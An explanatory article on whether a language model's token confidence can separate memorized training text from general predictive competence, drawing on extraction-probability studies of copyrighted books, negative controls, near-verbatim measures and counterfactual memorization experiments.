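# Can token confidence distinguish memorized specifics from general competence in language models?

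## What is token confidence, and what can make it high?

Token confidence is the probability that a language model assigns to a particular next token, based on the text before it. The model writes by computing this probability for every token in its vocabulary, picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. When nearly all the probability falls on one token, the model may have memorized a training passage word for word, it may have learned a fact, or the token may be one that any fluent reader could predict from the context. The probability alone does not identify the cause. The difference matters in copyright disputes over books used as training data, and to developers who want to remove some content from a model without damaging everything else.

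### From text to probabilities

A token is a word or a piece of a word. In English, most tokens are whole words, but tokenizers split words in other languages into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German example of 12 words.

For each possible next token, the network computes a raw score called a logit. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Since e^1.2 is about 3.32 and the four powers add up to about 7.49, "all" gets a probability of 0.44. The other three get 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.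 If the text being studied continues with "that", the relevant confidence is 0.08, even though "all" scored higher.

Token confidence also depends on the temperature and on whether the model has been post-trained. Temperature is a number that divides the scores before softmax, and lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95 without changing the network. Developers train a base model only to predict text. A post-trained model is the same network after further training to follow instructions, match human preferences and reason through problems. That training shifts the probabilities, so a confidence measured on a chatbot may not hold for its base model.

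Log-loss is the negative logarithm of confidence, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token at 0.5 has a log-loss of 1 bit, "all" at 0.44 has 1.18 bits, "that" at 0.08 has 3.64, and a token at 0.99 has 0.014. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a run of tokens is the product of their confidences, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Small differences in confidence compound quickly. Over fifty tokens, a confidence of 0.99 per token gives a joint probability of 0.61, while 0.9 gives 0.005. Extraction probability, the chance that a model given a passage's opening generates the exact continuation, is calculated from this product.

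Log-loss is also what training drives down. At every position in the training text, the training program computes the log-loss of the token that actually comes next and adjusts the network to reduce the average. Any means of reducing it will do. Storing the passage works, and so does learning the grammar, or the fact, or the trick of copying a name from three lines up. The finished network contains some mixture of all these, and the mixture yields one number per token. (Nor does a high number guarantee a correct prediction. Whether tokens at 0.9 turn out right nine times in ten is a matter of calibration.)

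Entropy describes the whole distribution at a position, where confidence describes one token. Pecina and Helcl (2025), in *Statistical language modeling*, give the standard formula:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is the average log-loss over all possible tokens, weighted by each token's probability. For the four words above, it is 0.44 × 1.18 + 0.33 × 1.60 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.08 × 3.64, or about 1.75 bits. Four equally likely words would give 2 bits, and a single certain word would give 0.

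Equal confidence can go with different entropy, as two made-up positions with the same vocabulary show:

| | all | the | your | that | Confidence in "all" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.88 bits |
| Position B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.36 bits |

Position A has only one alternative token, while position B has three. When a token is nearly certain, the difference between confidence and entropy almost disappears. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a token with probability 0.99 leaves an entropy between 0.08 and 0.24 bits, however the remaining 0.01 is distributed, so entropy can add little about where the prediction came from. Confidence and entropy differ again when the text contains an unexpected word. If a model gives 0.97 to one word but the author wrote another, the author's word has low confidence even though the entropy at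 that position is low.

### Sources of high confidence

Many tokens are easy to predict because they only complete a word. *LiteToken* (2026), a paper on building token vocabularies, gives the example of "includ", which few endings can follow, such as "e", "ing", "es" and "ed". Grammar narrows the choice further, so after "her name was includ" only "ed" fits. Jurafsky and Martin point out a similar pattern in people. In a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950, players guess a text one letter at a time, and they guess wrong more often at the beginnings of words. Source code and mathematical notation also contain many predictable tokens, and *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) lists fragments of both, along with word endings, as typical low-entropy tokens.

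Copying from the prompt can produce high confidence on any text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the clearest example, a prompt that says "Repeat after me" followed by the first sentence of a Harry Potter novel. A good chatbot repeats the sentence, but it would also repeat one written that morning, which it could not have memorized. Copying is harder to spot when the prompt contains a plot summary that keeps some of the book's phrases.

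Patterns such as counting also have only one sensible continuation. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) give the example of a list that runs "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25:" and must continue with "0xf3". They call this reconstruction, and note that a model can reproduce such a sequence perfectly even if the sequence never occurred in training. Arithmetic is similar. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) imagine a training example that pairs 2 to the power of 100 with its 31-digit value. A model that can do the calculation doesn't need to have memorized those digits.

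Stock phrases can also make token confidence high. After the words "The murder was committed by", a model may favour "John Doe" because the name is such a common placeholder. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) uses this example to argue that the high probability would be weak evidence of memorization even if the exact sentence did occur in the training data. Longer boilerplate is harder to classify. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) classes legal disclaimers, licensing terms and HTML tags as frequently encountered text, but a software licence can be both very common and memorized in full.

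In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the prompt asks who wrote "The Origin of Species" and the model uses a learned fact to continue with "Charles" and then "Darwin". The first name carries most of the information. Few other words are likely after "Charles" in this context, so part of the model's confidence in "Darwin" comes from completing a famous name.

The remaining cause of high confidence is a memorized passage. Suppose a single web page mentions "eleven green umbrellas". English allows any number before the colour and any colour before the noun. If a model gives "eleven" a probability of 0.97 and then "green" 0.98, with nothing earlier in the prompt to suggest either word, by far the most likely explanation is that it memorized the phrase from that page or a copy of it.

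### One sentence, token by token

The sentence below is invented, and its probabilities are illustrative. Imagine that it stands on a web page under the heading "The Velmora collection", and that a model met the page often enough in training to store it. The number after each token is the model's confidence in it:

> Vel (0.97) mora (0.99) 's (0.98) boxes (0.96) 7 (0.97) , (0.99) 8 (0.99) and (0.98) 9 (0.99) reached (0.96) Canberra (0.97) , (0.98) Australia (0.98) , (0.97) safe (0.96) and (0.99) sound (0.99) , (0.97) with (0.96) eleven (0.97) green (0.98) umb (0.98) rellas (0.99) . (0.97)

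On these numbers "green" and "Australia" look the same. They separate only beside a second model, just as fluent, whose training data contained no copy of the page:

| Token | Text just before it | Model with the page | Model without the page | What the second model can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mora | Vel | 0.99 | 0.98 | the name in the heading |
| 9 | 7, 8 and | 0.99 | 0.97 | counting |
| Australia | Canberra, | 0.98 | 0.95 | a learned fact |
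| sound | safe and | 0.99 | 0.99 | a stock phrase |
| rellas | umb | 0.99 | 0.99 | the rest of the word |
| reached | boxes 7, 8 and 9 | 0.96 | 0.02 | very little |
| eleven | with | 0.97 | 0.01 | very little |
| green | with eleven | 0.98 | 0.02 | very little |

Without the page, the log-loss on "eleven" rises from 0.04 bits to 6.64, while the log-loss on "sound" does not change. Some entries in the last column are debatable. "Canberra, Australia" states a fact of geography, but the string also appears in many addresses, so a model could complete it from memory of the string alone.

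### Memorization, recall and predictability

Verbatim memorization means that a model has stored a specific training passage and can reproduce it word for word. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) point out in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* that researchers have no universally accepted definition of memorization, and some count near-copies as well. Whichever definition is used, it helps to separate what a model's weights hold (memorization) from what it outputs (extraction), as Cooper does, since a model can hold a passage that it never reproduces.

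Factual recall occurs when a model produces a learned fact, in any wording, because it has stored the link between the fact's parts. In an example from Satvaty and colleagues, the training data contain a sentence that states John Smith's phone number, and the model later reveals the number in a quite different sentence about calling him.

Linguistic predictability is how easily a token follows from grammar, common phrases, patterns or the preceding text, without knowledge of any one source.

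A famous quotation can fit more than one of these categories. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) discusses the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". A model that reliably completes the line from its first few words stores the wording in its weights. The line is also a stock phrase that appears in many unrelated training documents, and a model can learn separately that it is attributed to Gretzky. A model can also memorize some things and still be competent at others. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes networks that learn the common structure of their data and also memorize oddities, often with little harm to their performance elsewhere.

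### Three questions that are easy to merge

Arguments about what high confidence proves often run together three questions:

- Does the model store the text?
- Does its prediction depend on one particular document?
- Would a competent model without the text have predicted it anyway?

A model's outputs give only indirect evidence of what its weights store. The direct test of dependence on a document is to compare models trained with and without it, which is the idea behind counterfactual memorization. The last question requires a baseline. Cooper and colleagues argue that a high probability supports a claim of memorization only if it exceeds the probability the same model gives to comparable text it cannot have seen.

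For the umbrella sentence, which appears on a single web page, all the answers indicate memorization. The model stores the sentence, the prediction depends on that page, and no other model would have come up with it. Most people probably picture a case like this when they hear that a model has memorized something.

For the Gretzky line, the answer depends on whether "without the text" means without one document or without every copy. The model stores the line, but deleting any one page would change almost nothing because so many others contain the same words. A model trained on none of those pages would be unlikely to produce the exact wording. A study that removes one document tests only the first condition. Cooper and colleagues use the stricter meaning and count text as unseen only if the training data contain no near-duplicate of it. The authorship of "The Origin of Species" is a similar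 case because the model's knowledge of it doesn't depend on any single document, though the weights need to store only a link between a book and a name.

A competent model predicts the "9" in the numbered boxes without relying on any one document. Its weights might still hold that particular list word for word, but confidence can't show whether they do, because it would be high either way.

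## Does high probability on a long passage show verbatim memorization?

High probability on a long passage of ordinary prose usually does show verbatim memorization. In a run of 50 tokens, there are many points where the writer could have chosen different words, and a model that has not stored the wording loses probability at each of them. In the invented sentence about the Velmora boxes, the 24 token confidences multiply to 0.57 for the model that trained on the page. For the model that did not, the product could not exceed 0.000004, even if it gave probability 1 to every token except "reached", "eleven" and "green".

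However, high probability does not show which document the wording came from, and it is weak evidence of memorization when the passage is short or when any competent model could continue it.

### From token confidence to extraction probability

To measure extraction probability, researchers cut a training passage into a prefix, which they give to the model, and a suffix, whose probability they compute. The result is the product of the confidences in the suffix tokens, each taken with the prefix and all earlier suffix tokens in place:

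P(suffix | prefix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model gives each token a probability of 90%, the probability of a 50-token suffix is about 0.5%, and that of a 100-token suffix is about 0.003%. A common threshold for a 50-token suffix is 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean of at least about 87% per token.

A probability threshold of 0.1% corresponds to a total log-loss of about 10 bits across the 50-token suffix. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds 3.3 bits, so three such tokens reach the limit even if the other 47 have a probability of 1. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, derive a limit on token ranks from the same reasoning. A token that is not the model's top choice has a probability of at most 0.5, so it adds at least one bit. A suffix above the threshold can therefore include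 at most nine such tokens, and at most two from outside the top ten.

To measure a passage's probability, the researcher runs the whole passage through the model once and records the model's confidence in each token that actually comes next. This procedure, called teacher forcing, doesn't require generating any text.

The sampling method affects the result. The extraction studies discussed here mostly use top-k sampling with k = 40, which keeps only the 40 most likely tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling raises those probabilities a little, while discarding the other tokens gives any suffix with even one token outside the top 40 an extraction probability of exactly zero.

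### How many attempts would it take?

Older extraction tests gave a yes-or-no result. The researcher supplied the prefix, let the model take its top token at every step (greedy decoding) and checked whether the output matched the suffix. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that such a test misses. Pythia 12B, an open research model with 12 billion parameters, had top choices that matched the first 36 tokens of a training passage's suffix, but it ranked the next correct token second. Greedy decoding took the other token and diverged from the text. Once the correct token was supplied, every later token of the true suffix was the model's top choice, and with top-40 sampling the exact suffix had a probability of 16.2%.

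Hayes and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with (n, p)-discoverable extraction. A passage meets the definition if n independent attempts with the same prefix have a probability of at least p of producing the exact suffix at least once. When one attempt succeeds with probability q, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the condition is

1 − (1 − q)^n ≥ p, which gives n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

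At the 0.1% threshold, a 50% chance of extracting the passage takes 693 attempts (log 0.5 / log 0.999), and a 95% chance takes 2,995. For the Pythia passage, at 16.2%, a 50% chance takes four attempts.

Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by sampling 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the predicted ones. They leave the choice of n and p open because the acceptable risk depends on the content. For example, someone who can check a credit card number elsewhere needs the model to produce it only once.

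### Two hundred books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest application of this measure to individual works. The researchers tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that was part of the training data for Meta's Llama models and for Pythia. The researchers picked 100 books at random and chose the other 100 to include popular and obscure titles as well as works by authors who were suing Meta.

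For each book, the researchers took a window of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prefix and the last 50 as the suffix, and measured the suffix's extraction probability. They then moved forward 10 characters and repeated the measurement, which produced about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby* alone. The windows overlap heavily because outsiders don't know where the developers cut the text during training, and starting a window in a slightly different place may reveal more memorization. The researchers then computed coverage, the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one suffix whose extraction probability reaches a given threshold.

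| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
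| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on both books, but they memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covers about 96% of the *Harry Potter* book and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. It still covers 54% of *1984* at a 25% threshold, which counts only suffixes that the model would reproduce word for word at least one time in four.

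An average rate is a poor guide to any particular book. When the researchers drew random passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B passed the 0.1% threshold on about 0.6% of them. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, but a few were almost completely covered. Results also don't carry over between models of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B covered 3.9% and Qwen 2.5 72B covered 5.8%.

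Coverage also depends on how much text comes before the suffix. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B had 12.5% coverage with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Low coverage with short prefixes is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorized the text. But some long stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* stayed below the extraction threshold at every prefix length.

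High coverage doesn't guarantee that a model can produce a book from start to finish, because each measurement starts from 50 tokens of the real text. Cooper and colleagues tried to generate the whole *Harry Potter* book from its opening characters, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, a method that follows several likely continuations at once, and fed the output of Llama 3.1 70B back to it 50 tokens at a time. After that, they intervened only to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model predicted the end of the text. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the book, where 1 is a perfect match, and most differences were in formatting.

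### How unseen text scores

A negative control tests whether such numbers could arise without memorization. The book study ran two.

In one, the researchers gave *We Were Eight Years in Power* to Phi 4, a 14-billion-parameter model whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. With prefixes of up to 800 tokens, only four small areas reached a probability of 0.1%, and no text unique to the book did. Those areas contained famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech, which were very likely in Phi 4's training data from other sources.

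In the other control, the researchers tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the Llama 3.1 training cutoff. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no suffix in Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life* reached a probability of 10^−15. With prefixes of 200 tokens or more, only one of about 62,000 windows reached 10^−16, which is 13 orders of magnitude below the 0.1% threshold.

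The exceptions show where the inference from probability to memorization has to stop. Llama probably does store the copyright notice in Henry's novel, because the same boilerplate appears in a great many older books. Anyone who took the high probability as proof that the model had trained on the novel would be wrong. Attributing a memorized passage to one document requires a separate check for other copies. (Some studies also report that models complete texts which researchers had left out of training, although near-duplicates may have remained in the data.)

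A threshold of 0.1% is very cautious for prose. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues set the threshold from unseen text instead. They paired each of four books in the Llama training data with a later book by the same author, removed any quotations of older text from the later book, and used the highest suffix probability in the remaining text as the threshold. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and those lines would have wrongly raised the threshold.

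For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21. By this standard, the memorized share was 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*. In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one window exceeded the threshold.

Short suffixes need a much stricter test. The same researchers gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With 10-token suffixes, greedy decoding exactly reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but also 1.84% of the later passages, which the model had never seen. This false-alarm rate is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% for training passages and 0.04% for later ones. The 0.04% comes from a single later passage that repeats text from the training data.

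Converting these suffix probabilities to geometric means per token shows how much the meaning of a given confidence changes with the length and kind of text:

| Suffix probability | Suffix length | Mean confidence per token | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 tokens | 99.5% | Threshold calibrated on later Wikipedia text |
| 0.001 | 50 tokens | 87% | Threshold in the book study |
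| 0.0000089 | 50 tokens | 79% | Threshold calibrated on later Wikipedia text |
| 10^−16 | 50 tokens | 48% | Highest-scoring ordinary window in *Great Big Beautiful Life* |
| 10^−21 | 50 tokens | 38% | Highest bar from the paired books |
| 10^−27 | 50 tokens | 29% | Lowest bar from the paired books |

A mean probability of 40% per token can be evidence of memorization in 50 tokens of a novel, while 99% is not enough in 10 tokens of Wikipedia. The thresholds for novels don't automatically apply to other tests either. The window from Henry's book would have exceeded all of them, but it came from a test with longer prefixes, which tend to make any continuation easier to predict.

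Wuhrmann and colleagues had Pythia 6.9B continue extracts from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects and collected every run of six tokens in which each token had a confidence of at least 0.9. Only 41% of the 4,701 runs occurred anywhere in the training data. The share ranged from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs, whose long names recur throughout the biomedical literature. About a fifth of all the runs repeated part of the prompt. The true share of matches may be somewhat higher, because the search index split text into tokens differently from Pythia and could have missed some copies.

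A longer passage isn't stronger evidence of memorization when the text follows a pattern such as counting, so a numbered list should be compared with another list rather than a novel. An unusual prompt can also make a model output text it hasn't memorized. One published test searches for a prompt that is shorter than the target text and makes the model output it, and treats success as a sign of memorization. Cooper and colleagues found such a prompt for the Gretzky quotation using Llama 2 13B. They then found one for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained.

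Researchers still omit such checks. Cooper criticizes a study of GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek for reporting how much of various books the models could reproduce but not applying the same measure to books published after the models were trained. The coverage score was high for all three models, even though GPT-4o produced virtually no long verbatim spans. Without the control, we can't tell how much of that score comes from false positives.

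A passage can clear a calibrated bar and still be practically impossible to extract. If the suffix has a probability of 10^−21, it takes about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95% chance of generating it at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, though it memorized 68.5%. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage extractably memorized only if it clears the bar and can be generated in a realistic number of attempts.

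### Copies with small changes

Exact matching misses many memorized passages because changing one character can sharply lower the product of the token probabilities. In *The Great Gatsby*, for instance, two versions of a suffix may differ only in whether a space follows the dash in "money—that". A model that strongly favours one version can give the other zero probability.

The beam-search study from March 2026 instead measures near-verbatim extraction probability, the total probability of all suffixes within five token edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. There are too many such suffixes to add up directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just two tokens in a 50-token suffix. Random sampling is slow because a reliable estimate near the 0.1% threshold takes about 100,000 continuations per passage.

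Cooper and colleagues get around this by keeping the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adding up the probabilities of the finished continuations that lie within five edits of the original. The total is a lower bound, because the search may drop some valid variants. Computing it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 random samples. The method works on memorized text because a suffix that reaches the threshold can differ from the model's top choices only a few times.

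On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the choice of measure changed the extraction rate by a factor of four:

| Method | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Extraction probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

False-alarm rates stayed near zero throughout on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the training cutoff, even though a looser definition of a match could easily have raised them.

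Near-verbatim measurement added more extractable windows for larger models. On *The Great Gatsby*, it added 76 for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the exact suffix had a probability of zero. Few of the 1,606 were marginal cases, since their average near-verbatim probability was 8.6%, or about one success in 12 attempts.

The differences were mostly in spelling, punctuation and minor syntax, and the researchers suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel. A single very low-confidence token in an otherwise confident run may therefore reflect a variant of the text rather than a gap in what the model memorized.

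### Confidence inside a memorized passage

Because of the 10-bit limit, the model must have high confidence at nearly every token of a suffix above the 0.1% threshold. Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how entropy changes from token to token. They prompted Pythia models with 32 tokens of training text, generated the next 16 by greedy decoding and compared the output with the original. They averaged the entropy at each position over 10,000 passages that the model reproduced in full, 10,000 that it half reproduced and 10,000 where it got no token right.

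In the fully reproduced passages, entropy dropped as the continuation began, but only slightly because it was already low in the prefix. In the half-reproduced passages, it dropped and then rose again around the middle, where the output diverged from the original. In the passages with no correct tokens, it rose immediately.

Memorized text should show this profile, but predictable text would too. Chen and colleagues count a passage as memorized if greedy decoding reproduces it, and they do not compare the results with text from outside the training data. A 16-token match is much closer in length to the 10-token suffixes that produced false alarms in OLMo 2 than to the 50-token suffixes that produced almost none. Low entropy in the prefix could mean that the model had memorized the prefix as well, or that the whole passage was easy to predict.

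By their own counts for Pythia 12B, the first token of a fully reproduced continuation was on average slightly more common in the training data than the last token of the prefix. When the model got no tokens right, the first token of the continuation was rarer than the last token of the prefix by about a billion occurrences. Common tokens are generally easier to predict, so the groups probably differed in difficulty as well as in memorization. A fairer test would compare the entropy of memorized passages with that of text written after the training data was collected that the model also completes correctly.

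Chen and colleagues also trained a small network to predict which generated tokens would match the original, using the model's internal states, entropy and token frequency. For 16-token continuations from Pythia 12B, its predictions were right about 80% of the time on a nearly even mix of matches and misses. It predicted all 16 tokens correctly in only 11% of passages. Since a match counted as memorized whatever its cause, even perfect accuracy would have shown only that the network could predict when the model would reproduce the text.

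The same problem is more severe in *ROME* (Li, Zhao and Wen, 2024), which reports that language models are more confident about memorized items. *ROME* tested idioms, Chinese poems, proper nouns, disease names and factual questions, and counted an item as memorized if the model completed or answered it correctly. On one set of factual questions, Llama 2 13B gave its generated tokens an average probability of 0.84 when the answer was right and 0.54 when it was wrong. That shows a link between confidence and accuracy, but a model that guessed well from context would show the same link.

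Li and colleagues split the items at random into two groups and found no significant difference in confidence between them. This makes it unlikely that the gap in confidence between correct and wrong completions is due to chance, but it doesn't show whether the gap comes from memorization or predictability. Idioms come closest to a test of stored wording, since a model can seldom work out the end of an idiom from its meaning. Yet idioms show the smallest gap of the seven kinds of item that Li and colleagues report for models of this size, with an average probability of 0.43 for correct completions and 0.33 for wrong ones.

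## What happens to confidence when a text is left out of training?

If developers leave a text out of training, the model's confidence falls sharply on details that only that text supplied, but barely changes on words the model can predict from grammar, patterns or other documents. The size of the fall is therefore better evidence than confidence itself that the model depends on a document. But when a text exists in many copies, removing one of them may have no visible effect, even if the model stores the text word for word. And if a large model trains on a text only once, the effect of leaving it out is often too small to detect.

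### Subtracting what other texts can teach

Counterfactual memorization is how much better models predict a text when it was in their training data than when it was not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the idea from research on classifiers and defined it as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

Here x is the text, S is a random subset of the available training data, and A(S) is the model trained on S. M is a score for how well that model predicts x, and E is the average over many subsets and training runs. Zhang and colleagues use per-token accuracy for M. At each position, they give the model the true preceding tokens and check whether its top prediction matches the next token.

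Suppose models trained on a standard legal notice predict 95% of its tokens correctly, and models trained without it predict 93%. The notice's score is the difference, 0.02. For a local news report, the figures are 80% and 25%, so its score is 0.55. The models predict the news report less accurately than the notice, but they have memorized far more of it.

The subtraction works because both groups of models learn from the same kind of data. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on the memorization of private data, explains that anything a model could learn about the text from the rest of the data cancels out.

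Accuracy is a coarser measure than confidence. A token whose confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.6 is still the model's top choice, so accuracy doesn't change, although the log-loss rises from 0.01 to 0.74 bits. Averaging over a document also dilutes small details. In the invented sentence about the Velmora boxes, the model without the page had almost no chance of predicting "reached", "eleven" and "green". If it got the other 21 tokens right, the sentence would score 3/24, or 0.125. On a page of 500 tokens that both models otherwise predicted equally well, the same three words would add only 0.006, though the difference would still be obvious in a token-by-token comparison.

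### Twelve hundred small models

To score texts, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three datasets, which contained news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia. Each model trained on a random 25% of about two million documents, so any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. This meant they could score every document in a dataset with the same 400 models. They rejected comparing just two models that differ only in whether they trained on a text, because random variation between training runs obscures the effect of one text and every text would need its own pair of models.

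These are some of the scores from the news dataset:

| Document | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|
| Announcement entirely in capital letters | 0.65 |
| Page partly in Arabic | 0.58 |
| Recipe for pork soup with noodles | 0.58 |
| Report on a Texas student's suspension | 0.28 |
| Stock-options notice built from a template | 0.04 |

A high score can reflect unusual form as much as unusual content. Capital letters, tables and foreign languages are hard to predict for a model trained mostly on ordinary English prose, so training on the document itself helps the model predict it much better. Someone looking for private details therefore could not rely on the highest scores alone to find them. Reports of particular events usually scored in the middle or upper range, while templates, such as notices that differed only in the company and the prices, scored lowest.

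Zhang and colleagues also added each document's two accuracies together and called the sum its simplicity. Memorization peaked at intermediate simplicity. Easy documents left little room for improvement, while the hardest were so irregular that even models trained on them predicted them poorly. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so two accuracies can differ greatly only if their sum is near 1.

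The scores come from models with about 112 million parameters, trained for 60 epochs (complete passes through the data). Accuracy on unseen text began to fall after about five epochs, a sign of overfitting. By the end, average accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points higher on training documents than on unseen ones in all three datasets. At some point in training, 99.5% of the news articles scored above 0.1. A score of 0.1 was therefore common in this experiment, and it would mean something quite different for a model that trained on each document once.

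### When other copies remain

Templates score low partly because leaving out one document doesn't leave out its near-duplicates. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each copy had a 25% chance of entering a model's training data. If a document had ten other copies, only about 6% (0.75^10) of the models trained without it would also lack all the others. With twenty other copies, the share would be about 0.3%.

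Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual scores (correlation −0.39). In tests of whether a model reproduces its training text, by contrast, repetition makes reproduction more likely. A model can store a repeated passage, such as the Gretzky line, without depending on any one page, so a low counterfactual score does not show that the model has failed to store the text.

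The same models can help trace a prediction to its source. Counterfactual influence is how much better models predict one text when a different text was in their training data. In one example, a news article about a book by the former Pope Benedict XVI had a memorization score of 0.17, and training on it raised accuracy by 0.12 on an almost identical article from another website. In another, two outlets covered the same turkey recall in different words. One report had a memorization score of 0.21, but training on it raised accuracy on the other by only 0.04, so most of the gain did not carry over. For a typical unseen article, no single training document had much influence.

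### Deleting what the model can complete

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, removed many passages at once. They trained models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. Then they gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 sequences, which they deleted from the training data before training a new model from scratch.

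The result depended on what counted as a copy. When the researchers deleted only exact 50-token matches, the new model still completed about 40% of the sequences. When they used the strictest filter, which deleted any 50-token stretch of training text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the new model completed about 1%. These shares stayed fairly stable across model sizes.

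Many of the completions that survived filtering came from near-duplicates. A copy with one different word in the middle escapes the exact filter, but the model can learn nearly all of the original from it. Liu and colleagues took a random sample of the surviving sequences and found close variants of every one in the training data. With stricter filters, the surviving completions shifted from useful text such as famous quotations towards patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no creative generalization, meaning completions that neither similar texts nor a recognizable pattern could explain.

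This is good evidence that models of this size don't reproduce distinctive 50-token passages by chance. But the 1% figure may underestimate how much a competent model could predict without training on the passage. Five tokens can be a stock phrase, so the strictest filter also deletes text that would teach the model general patterns of the language. Some of the lost completions may have been predictable sequences whose patterns had become too rare in the data for the model to learn.

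The test also gives only a yes-or-no result, which can hide a large fall in confidence. Under greedy decoding, a model that gives each of 25 suffix tokens a probability of 0.99 completes the sequence, and so does a model that gives each a probability of 0.6. The extraction probability is 0.78 for the first model and 0.000003 for the second. A sequence that a model still completes after exact copies are removed from training could therefore have lost almost all of the probability that those copies had given it.

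Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-deletion test on OLMo-2-1B, an open model. They selected 1,000 sequences the model could complete, replaced every training sequence that contained any of them word for word, and trained a new version on 210 billion tokens. The new version still completed 74.4% of them, according to the main text, though a supplement puts the share at "above 60%". Many of the sequences the original model had memorized were licences and other boilerplate, which circulate in many slightly different versions. This may explain why the share was higher than in the first study. Some of the failures may not be due to the deletion, because the original model's completion rate also varied during training. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not test the stricter filters, so they have no figure to compare with the 1%.

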